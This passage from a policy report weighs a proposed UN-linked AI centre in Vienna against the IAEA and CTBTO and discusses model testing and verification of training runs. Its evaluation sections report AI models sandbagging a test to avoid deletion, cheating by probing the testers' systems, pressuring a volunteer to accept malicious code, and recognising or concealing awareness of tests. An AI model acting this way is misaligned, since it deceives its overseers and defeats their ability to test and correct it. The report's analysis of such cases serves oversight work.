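Pröll's assurance about regulation therefore doesn't fully settle what the centre could do. Even without any power to regulate, it could test dangerous models before release if the companies agreed or a government obliged them to. Without such an obligation, testing would depend on the companies' goodwill and would be weakest with those least willing to cooperate. A government deciding whether to join would learn more from asking how the centre gets access to models than from asking whether it makes rules.

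### Why autonomous weapons are a separate negotiation

Austria openly wants binding law on weapons, but its weapons diplomacy is older than the plan for the centre and runs through other forums. The centre would therefore not necessarily oversee weapons, even though Meinl-Reisinger called for binding law in the statement in which she backed the centre, and also recommended Vienna as a neutral hub for overseeing technology.

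In 2023 Austria became the first country to submit a UN resolution on regulating autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The General Assembly adopted it by a large majority. A second resolution followed in 2024 and led to consultations among states in New York in May 2025. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but these two showed that most governments wanted the issue addressed.

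Austria also hosted a two-day conference on AI weapons in Vienna in April 2024. More than 900 people from 142 states attended, according to News.at's *Wiener Konferenz zu KI-Waffensystemen fordert Regulierung*. Alexander Schallenberg, then foreign minister, told them that the technology was advancing faster than politics and that there was little time to act. In their closing statement, the participants called for international rules and for human control over the use of force. They called the situation their generation's "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. Most AI weapons were still in development at the time, but both sides in Russia's war against Ukraine were already flying drones that relied less and less on soldiers to steer them.

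The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks began in 2014, and a group of government experts has since worked on elements of a possible agreement. The group's mandate leaves open whether that agreement would be legally binding, the question Austria cares about most. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and because the group works by consensus, either country can delay progress on them. Austria's term on the Security Council will give it a prominent place to argue its case, but states are working on the rules in Geneva.

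The UN has kept military AI out of its civilian work on AI. Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue deals with it, so they would be the wrong forum for Austria to seek a mandate on weapons. Other states also keep the two separate. In November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, passed a Russian resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the draft no longer covered military uses.

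There are also practical reasons for the separation. Rules on autonomous weapons concern how much control a soldier or commander must keep over an attack. A cheap drone that picks its own targets may contain no frontier model, so a capability threshold for frontier models would not cover it. Armies are also unlikely to show their weapons to a centre where companies and scientists from many countries work together.

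Civilian AI and weapons overlap when an army buys a frontier model. A civilian centre's findings on what that model can do, or how often it fails, would be useful to the experts in Geneva. But if Austria wrote weapons into the centre's mandate, it would needlessly expose the project to American and Russian objections to binding weapons rules. Pröll left weapons out of his November description of the centre, and Austria would be wise to leave them out of the concept it writes in 2027.

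## Are the nuclear agencies in Vienna a good model?

Austria cites both the IAEA and the CTBTO as precedents, while Støre named only the IAEA. The two agencies do different work. IAEA inspectors count nuclear material inside a country, with its government's agreement, while the CTBTO's sensors detect nuclear explosions from far away. Neither agency is a regulator, though Vindobona credited Vienna with decades of experience in "regulating" risky technologies. National authorities license reactors and supervise the companies that run them.

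### How the IAEA began

Before creating the IAEA, governments discussed a much bolder proposal. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear energy and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics as reasons the plan failed. The Soviet Union also suspected that the plan would make American dominance permanent.

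President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He called for an agency that would spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. On 23 October 1956, 81 nations unanimously approved its founding treaty, the Statute, which entered into force on 29 July 1957, a little over three and a half years after the speech, according to IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). A preparatory commission arranged the first General Conference, which met in Vienna that October and chose the city as the agency's permanent seat, according to the IAEA.

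The new agency was an autonomous organisation within the UN system, with its own treaty, members and budget. Austria could mean this kind of body by "under the umbrella of the United Nations". The IAEA now has 180 member states, which meet every year in the General Conference. A 35-member Board of Governors examines the budget and makes recommendations to the Conference (Nuclear Engineering International, *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*). The Board also judges whether a state has broken its obligations, which is where most of the political fights take place.

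The IAEA's founders gave it the job of helping countries use nuclear energy and making sure, as far as it could, that nobody used this help for military purposes. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the agency's first safeguards guidelines, from the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

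Inspectors got their main task from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty and admit inspectors only to the civilian facilities they choose to offer.

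### Safeguards, step by step

Most of the work is bookkeeping. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the accounting and evaluation in detail. In outline, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material and facilities.
2. Each facility counts and measures its material and submits an itemised list showing the type, quantity, form and exact location of everything, along with any changes since the last report.
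3. The IAEA checks the balance. The stock at the start of the period, plus deliveries, minus removals, minus the stock at the end should come to zero, apart from measurement error. A larger gap means that material is missing or that somebody has measured badly.
4. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras, so that they can tell whether anybody has touched the material between visits.
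5. During a visit, inspectors compare the books with what is there. They weigh and measure material, and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium.
6. Analysts in Vienna compare these results with trade data that states volunteer and with open sources such as news reports, company announcements and scientific articles. Roughly once a year, they draw a conclusion about each state.
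7. If the evidence points to a breach, the Board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. It then reports the state to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that the IAEA checks whether a state's declaration is both "correct" and "complete". Inspectors can check correctness by going to the declared places and counting what is there. Completeness is much harder to check, because they have to look for places that nobody has told them about. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared material. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in states that agree to it.

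*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the agency can also ask for a special inspection when it considers the information from routine inspections insufficient. Its inspectors still cannot force their way in.

The accounting depends on a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody could make a nuclear bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. With this unit, the agency can turn the vague task of making sure nobody builds a bomb into a measurable one. For instance, it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran.

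Before the attacks of June 2025, for example, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which up to 265 kilograms was uranium-235. At 25 kilograms each, that makes between ten and eleven significant quantities. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, similarly states that the material would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

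The IAEA's work costs less than one might expect. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). It has roughly 2,500 staff. In 2025 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, and it drew conclusions for 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is about ten inspection days and €120,000 of the verification budget per facility.

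But member states are reluctant to pay even this much. They froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 level, although the agency is responsible for more nuclear material than ever. The EU complained that €124.2 million of the contributions for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid.

### Iran, a success and then a failure

IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at sites in Iran that the government had never declared. The agency had been investigating these sites since 2018, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). In June 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, and on 12 June its Board found Iran in non-compliance.

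The inspectors succeeded in finding something Iran had hidden from them, whereas in Iraq safeguards had failed to detect that the country's declaration was incomplete. But the investigation took about seven years to reach a formal finding. Nuclear programmes move slowly enough for a finding to be useful after that long, but a frontier AI model becomes ordinary within about a year.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the Board's vote, and the United States soon joined. The agency has had no access to the bombed sites since. In February 2026, when a second war broke out, it stopped all its field work in Iran, and it has since returned only to the Bushehr power plant. According to an IAEA (2026) statement to the Board in June, the agency has lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, including the highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can no longer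 rely on seals and cameras to account for the material, so they would have to find and measure it again.

The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times before doing so on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and either could veto sanctions in the Council. In November the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

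Governments disagree about who is to blame. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of withholding information and access. Iran, Russia and China answered that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats had ended, as Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports. Iran clearly has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but governments have now seen that a country can admit them for decades and still have the inspected sites bombed. A government asked to declare its largest data centres might reasonably worry that it was drawing up a list of targets.

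Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. He supports the idea of such an agency and thinks it would need expert, highly international staff whom almost all sides trust to care only about the facts. He wrote that the IAEA largely has such staff and that nobody really doubted its main conclusions about Iran. The war still happened, which shows that a good inspectorate can settle an argument about facts but cannot make governments respond to them peacefully.

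### The CTBTO, a preparatory body for 30 years

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996. According to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, 187 states have signed it and 178 have ratified it. It is still not in force. The negotiators listed 44 states that then had nuclear power or research reactors and required all of them to ratify before the treaty could take effect.

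The nuclear test ban treaty is still missing nine ratifications. Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States as having signed but not ratified it, and India, North Korea and Pakistan as not having signed. Russia had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. In a 2025 declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supporters of the treaty regretted that the nine states had made no further progress "for many years".

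The organisation in Vienna known as the CTBTO is, strictly speaking, its Preparatory Commission. The signatories set up the Commission in 1996 to have a monitoring network ready when the treaty took effect. The treaty has still not taken effect, so the CTBTO itself does not yet exist, but the Commission has kept building the network. By November 2025 it had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities.

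The network uses four kinds of sensor, according to the CTBTO. There are 170 seismic stations for shockwaves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations for sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations for very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 stations that sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. Sixteen laboratories support them. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses it and passes it on to the member states. The system has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to a CTBTO (2026) fact sheet.

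The Commission has lasted partly because its members benefit from it immediately. Its monitoring stations also record earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, so a government has reasons to host one even if it doubts that the treaty will ever take effect. States that have not ratified the treaty can also pay and take part. One of them, the United States, has been the largest contributor for most of the Commission's history.

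The main reason, however, is that shockwaves cross borders, so North Korea could not hide its nuclear tests by refusing to sign. AI developers can train a model without producing as distinctive a signal, so an AI centre would depend much more on cooperation.

The Commission has no right to send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty is in force. In the meantime, it held a practice inspection in Hungary in 2024 and chose Namibia to host a full-scale one in 2026. Even under the treaty, the staff in Vienna would supply data and analysis, and governments would decide for themselves whether somebody had tested a bomb.

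Of the two agencies, the CTBTO is therefore closer to Pröll's November description of the centre. He could fairly cite the CTBTO as a technical body that informs governments without regulating them, but it is a less convincing example of how such a body would get its information.

### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

Most of the scholarly dispute concerns the IAEA. The historian Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Guterres and others took up the idea that year. It appeals because both technologies can do great good and great harm, and with either one, an accident or attack in one country could affect many others.

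Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, makes one of the most detailed cases for this model. He proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safety standards, monitor whether developers follow them, and help countries gain access to AI. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, much as the IAEA's safeguards began with a few small reactors and grew into an intrusive system over several decades.

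He answers three common objections. The first is that AI is intangible software. He accepts this of the finished model, but says that training it takes enormous numbers of chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity. The second is that governments do not agree on the danger. He replies that the major powers already see a national security problem and that tests of new models will provide evidence on the rest. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he disputes, since most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting non-compliance.

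Belfield also argues that AI has fewer advanced producers than nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates export controls, covers goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. He expects an agency could concentrate on five to ten large companies.

This argument is strong as long as the best models need the most computing power. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers found significantly better algorithms or learned to spread training over many sites. An agency that watched only the largest data centres would then miss some important models.

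His third comparison is with the bargain behind safeguards. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), states voluntarily accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA keeps its side of the bargain by funding projects in fields such as cancer treatment and farming, and it expects to have €129.1 million for this technical cooperation in 2026. For AI, Belfield would offer advanced chips, but only countries whose regulation the new agency had certified could import them.

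The remaining argument is that governments competing over AI may still share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from criminals and preventing test agents from breaking into hospitals. The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. In a study included in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

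The Swiss-based ethicist Peter Kirchschläger goes further than Belfield. In *Atomtechnologie als Vorbild*, a 2024 guest article for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, he called on the UN to create an International Data-Based Systems Agency. (He prefers the term "data-based systems" to "artificial intelligence".) The agency would promote the safe and peaceful use of the technology, protect human rights, and have regulatory powers to help control which AI products reach the market. He considers the IAEA the best model because it is one of the few UN organisations "with teeth".

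Kirchschläger's account of the IAEA is too generous. He says the agency, with its strong enforcement mechanisms, restrained nuclear research after Hiroshima. Governments created it twelve years after Hiroshima, partly to spread nuclear technology, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs by the end of its first year. The IAEA operates with the consent of its members and cannot enforce anything on its own, and an AI version would face similar limits, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. The IAEA has also never decided which reactors may go on sale, so Kirchschläger's agency would be considerably more powerful than its model. The IAEA's record is therefore not a good reason to want such an agency, though there may be others.

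### Where the comparison breaks down

Critics objected to the nuclear model almost as soon as it became popular. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, called the two fields "very different". AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the main difference is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. It says this makes a policy based on the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed".

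Nuclear safeguards separate peaceful from military use largely by tracking material. Uranium in a declared power plant is in peaceful use, but if it goes missing, it may not be. An AI model, by contrast, can find a security hole for a software company and later exploit one for a criminal without leaving its server. An inspector who knew where the model was would learn very little about how people were using it.

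AI models are also harder to account for than nuclear material because they can be copied. Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that if somebody steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, 8 kilograms are missing. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Chips can be counted, but they do not emit radiation, so a hidden stock of them is harder to detect than one of uranium, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a work that Hatz reviews. Even a perfect count of chips would not let an agency recall a published model, and Sastry and colleagues note that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

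AI inspectors would also have no agreed unit to count. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that AI capabilities have no equivalent. It warns that unless supporters of an "IAEA for AI" solve this, they will copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation", meaning an agency with governors and inspectors but no reliable way of measuring what AI systems can do. Capability thresholds are an attempt to fill this gap, but they are harder to apply consistently than a fixed quantity such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. A model's score can depend on who tests it and how, and it can change after an update.

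Private ownership of AI models need not rule out inspections like the IAEA's. Private companies run nuclear power plants in Japan and several other countries, and IAEA inspectors visit those plants too. The safeguards agreement binds the state, which then requires its companies to keep records and admit inspectors. An AI agency could work the same way in any country whose government joined. The difficulty is that it would need a few particular governments to join, above all those of the United States and China, because they have jurisdiction over nearly all the important AI companies.

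Perhaps the biggest difference is which countries the agency would need to inspect first. The great powers backed the IAEA from the start, but mostly to inspect other countries. Full safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons, and the agency has never verified how many warheads the United States or Russia has. An agency for frontier AI would have to begin with the leading countries, because they have the models. Even a fully equipped AI agency, if it followed the IAEA closely, would inspect countries such as Austria and Kenya thoroughly but visit American and Chinese laboratories only by invitation.

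Great powers can reach an agreement despite their rivalry. The IAEA dates from a tense phase of the Cold War, as Röhrlich notes. But the Baruch Plan, the one serious attempt to put the leading powers' own programmes under international control, failed.

### What an AI centre could borrow

Few scholars recommend copying the IAEA as a whole. Many of the works in Hatz's review favour combining features of several organisations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the civil aviation agency ICAO. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because people can also learn what will not work. This is a sensible way to read Austria's reference to the two agencies, and some of their features would suit a Vienna centre well.

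The CTBTO's preparatory commission is the most useful model. Governments that want an AI centre could likewise start its technical work before a treaty is in force and before the largest powers have joined. They would gain trained staff, tested methods and a habit of working together. The Commission is still preparatory after 30 years because its treaty cannot enter into force until every state on a named list ratifies it. The founders of an AI centre should avoid making its existence depend on a similar condition.

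Both agencies also keep fact-finding separate from punishment. Their technical staff report what they find, and governments decide what to do about it. This division would fit Pröll's promise that the centre would not regulate, and it would help the staff keep the trust that Brundage considers essential. The drawback, as Iran shows, is that governments may do nothing for a year or start a war.

The IAEA's practice of comparing several sources also applies to AI. Krawec examined 24 of the agency's verification tools to see whether each could have a counterpart in AI, without arguing for or against an "IAEA for AI". Of the three she discusses at length, she rates a shared database of open sources as the most feasible. It would collect model releases, company disclosures, patents and shipping information, and building it would not require consent from governments or companies. Voluntary reports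 from developers come next. She rates compulsory lists of data-centre hardware as low in feasibility because they would require a central authority with the power to demand them.

A centre in Vienna could begin with the open-source database in its first year, add voluntary reports as companies came to trust it, and introduce compulsory declarations once states had agreed to them. The IAEA also expanded its safeguards in stages, from a few small reactors to most of the world's civilian nuclear material. AI is developing much faster than nuclear power did, so the centre would have far less time to expand. It would also have to protect confidential declarations, as the IAEA does, or companies would stop making them.

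Under the nuclear model, countries accept inspection in return for benefits. That arrangement would work for AI only if somebody supplied the benefits. Eisenhower could offer nuclear material and know-how because the United States had plenty of both. Austria has no frontier models or advanced chips to offer, so the "AI for peace and development" in its November outline would need partners that have them. Without such partners, poorer countries would accept the duties of a safeguards system and get little in return.

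## What could an international centre check about a frontier model?

In October the Austrian Chancellery named three technical tasks a centre could help with: evaluating AI models, standards and confidence-building measures. The Vienna centre could evaluate models with methods specialists already use, although the results are less certain than a weight or radiation reading. Checking how a company trained a model is much further from practical use. Collecting incident reports, which would count as a confidence-building measure, needs the least equipment and could start first.

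### How a model test works

Testers want to know what a model can do and how it behaves when nobody is steering it. These need different tests.

Testers can measure a dangerous ability with something like a drug trial. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological weapons attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model adds. This comes closer to the real risk than an exam does, because a model can answer textbook questions correctly and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. But it takes volunteers, supervisors and a lot of time. Hacking tests are easier to automate. Testers build a closed network of computers, let the model attack it and record how far it gets.

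Testers study a model's behaviour by putting it in a situation where it could do harm and watching what it does. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude, one not yet released.

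*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) often depend heavily on the wording of the task, the software around the model and the computing power it may use while answering. Two competent laboratories could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of a capability threshold. A common standard would specify the tools, the time and the number of attempts allowed. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked for common standards of this kind, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

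States could hardly agree on a threshold without such a standard, but the centre would have to revise it constantly. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. International standards bodies, however, often need years to agree on a text.

### What access testers need

If the centre had only the public interface, it could not test a model until the model went on sale, and the company's safeguards would interfere with tests of dangerous tasks. When a model refuses to help design a virus, the tester cannot tell whether it has the ability to do so. A criminal who had bypassed the safeguards would not face the same refusal. Testers therefore ask for a version with the safeguards switched off, which a company will provide only under an agreement.

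Testers also want to read the model's reasoning, the working text that frontier models produce before they answer. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls reading this text a primary way to find out whether a model has recognised a test. Access is voluntary and uneven. In the British case study, Souly and colleagues had the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. Some testers also want to examine a model's internals, the numerical activity inside the network while it works, which may contain signs that do not appear in the text.

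Company records contain information that no test of a finished model can reveal. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, examined Anthropic's internal data this autumn to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). For METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

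Outsiders cannot check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

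His argument is reasonable, and every company would make it to the Vienna centre. A UN body would probably get even less than METR, because a company would have to assume that whatever it gave the centre might reach dozens of governments. Member states would then have to take the centre's conclusions largely on trust. METR negotiated the right to always disclose whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts, and the centre should negotiate the same right.

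### Who tests now, and what a centre would add

The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. Accascina (2026) writes in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under voluntary agreements with the large developers. He asks why two countries should have this assurance and the other 191 UN members should not.

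The figure of 191 overstates the gap. Australia has its own institute, and AISI agreed in May to share research findings with it. A joint statement with Germany on the safety of advanced AI followed in June. In November Britain and Norway announced that AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, would share knowledge about testing and about the abilities and risks of advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations, but it gives Norway, one of the two countries behind the Call, some of what it wants from a new institution. Such bodies also compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

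Most UN members have no such arrangement. A ministry in Moldova or Kenya can read what AISI publishes, but it cannot commission tests from AISI or see its unpublished findings. A centre could take requests from these governments, for example to test how much a new model would help someone attack the type of control system their power stations use. It could also explain results to officials in governments that have no specialists, and train specialists for them. Moldova's president asked for roughly this kind of help at the leaders' meeting in October.

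Testing models' hacking abilities would also be risky for the centre. In July, during AISI's own tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a piece of public software and created fake accounts to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says nobody was harmed, and it has since rebuilt its test environment and monitoring. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports other cases that summer in which a testing contractor had mistakenly given models internet access. A new international centre could lose control of a test just as an experienced national institute did. If a test agent broke into a foreign hospital from a UN building in Vienna, the problem would be diplomatic as well as technical. The centre would do well to leave hacking tests to established institutes until it has a secure environment of its own.

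### When a model recognises the test

Frontier models increasingly consider whether they are being tested. In one British trial before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

In a study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models were worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. The gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better under observation. The models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases, but in only 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones.

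Models responded to warnings very differently depending on what they inferred the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that the testers were interested in warnings, it followed them 61 per cent of the time. When it inferred that they were checking whether it could resist malicious instructions planted in its material, the rate fell to 23 per cent, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers cautioned that six models are a small sample and that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones.

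Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, so a centre could not correct its results by assuming that every model is a little worse than its test suggests. An outside tester without OpenAI's records would have seen only the test scores and judged all six models too harshly.

Tests can show that a model has an ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may not have tried. IAPS's policy explainer *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that models with high scores on a chemistry test would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted wrong ones. If a model did this in Vienna, the centre would wrongly conclude that it was below a capability threshold.

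High scores need checking too, because models cheat. In one AISI hacking test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alarm. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum, since its monitor may miss some.

Testers have partial remedies for the problem of models recognising tests. Souly and colleagues built scenarios that the four models they tested could not reliably tell from real use. But OpenAI found that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, so testers have to keep rebuilding it. Reading a model's reasoning text helps as long as the model writes down its suspicions, and Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at concealing them. AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by two recent Claude models,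 but could not rule out that they were behaving differently because they knew they were being tested.

Evaluation is still worth doing, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability gives governments something to act on, and testers can compare models under the same conditions. But the centre should not issue certificates of safety. It could responsibly report what its testers found, what access they had, the conditions of the tests, and how often the model mentioned being tested. As tests of behaviour become less reliable, records of real use become more valuable. Companies hold these records, so the centre's agreements with them should cover records as well as models.

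### Verifying a large training run

Testing has to wait until a model exists, but training a large one takes months and a great deal of hardware, so governments could in principle learn about it while it is under way. If they had promised to announce every training run above a certain size, inspectors checking that promise would have to start with the hardware and work out which models were trained on it.

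An international centre would start by counting chips, which it could follow from the factory through sales records and serial numbers. It would lose track of some through resale and smuggling. It could find large data centres from satellite images, building permits and power connections, and could gather much of this evidence without the owner's permission. Small sites are harder to find, as are chips that a company rents in someone else's building.

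Counting a company's chips gives only an upper limit on what it could have done with them. The same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and the two uses look identical from outside.

For the rest, inspectors would depend on the companies' own reports. Developers usually keep their use of computing power secret from competitors, but in September Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These evaluators would be the closest thing yet to resident inspectors, although they would be there at the company's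 invitation.

Inspectors could compare the training run a company reports with the hardware it has. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetical operations it takes. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 29,000 such chips busy for 100 days. If a company had that many chips running for that long but declared a run of half the size, inspectors would want to know what the remaining capacity had been used for. The company might answer that it had been serving customers or running small experiments, and inspectors could not confirm this from arithmetic alone.

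Chip-based checks are meant to verify how a model was trained and where the chips are. In one design, the chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model during training, and the company keeps a log of the data and settings it used. Inspectors later pick a short stretch of the log, repeat that training on their own machines and check whether they get the same fingerprint. A company that had secretly trained something else would struggle to invent a log that matched. In another design, a chip sends signed replies to servers at known places, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip can be.

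Manufacturers already sell AI chips that can produce a signed statement of the basic software they are running, but there is no complete verification system that rival states would trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study, sets out six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistle-blowers. Its researchers noted that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

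Governments can rely today on rough chip counts, satellite images, voluntary company figures and reviews like METR's. Methods of verification that use the chips themselves are still mostly at the research stage. A Vienna centre could take part in that research, since governments would more readily trust a device that their own engineers had helped test by attacking it. It would be premature for the centre's founding concept to promise verified limits on training.

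### Why a fixed computing threshold goes out of date

Developers need less and less computing power to reach a given ability, so even a perfect count of operations would stop being useful unless somebody kept changing the threshold.

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and related it to computing power with the formula

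C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability score, F the number of operations in its training, k the gain from extra computing power, and b the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's Llama models, each with the same training method in several sizes, they put k at 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for the same capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

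So if a capability takes 10²⁶ operations now, it will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. Completing those operations in 100 days would require 29,000 H100 chips now, 4,800 in a year and 800 in two. Inspectors could hardly overlook 29,000 chips, but 800 would fit into an ordinary commercial data centre.

The factor of six is uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from no gain to a factor of 50, and the researchers distrust the family with the highest figures. The other two suggest a factor of four or five. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of three. Ho and colleagues got nine when they looked at the models with the best algorithms rather than the highest capability. The table shows how much these differences matter for a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

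| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
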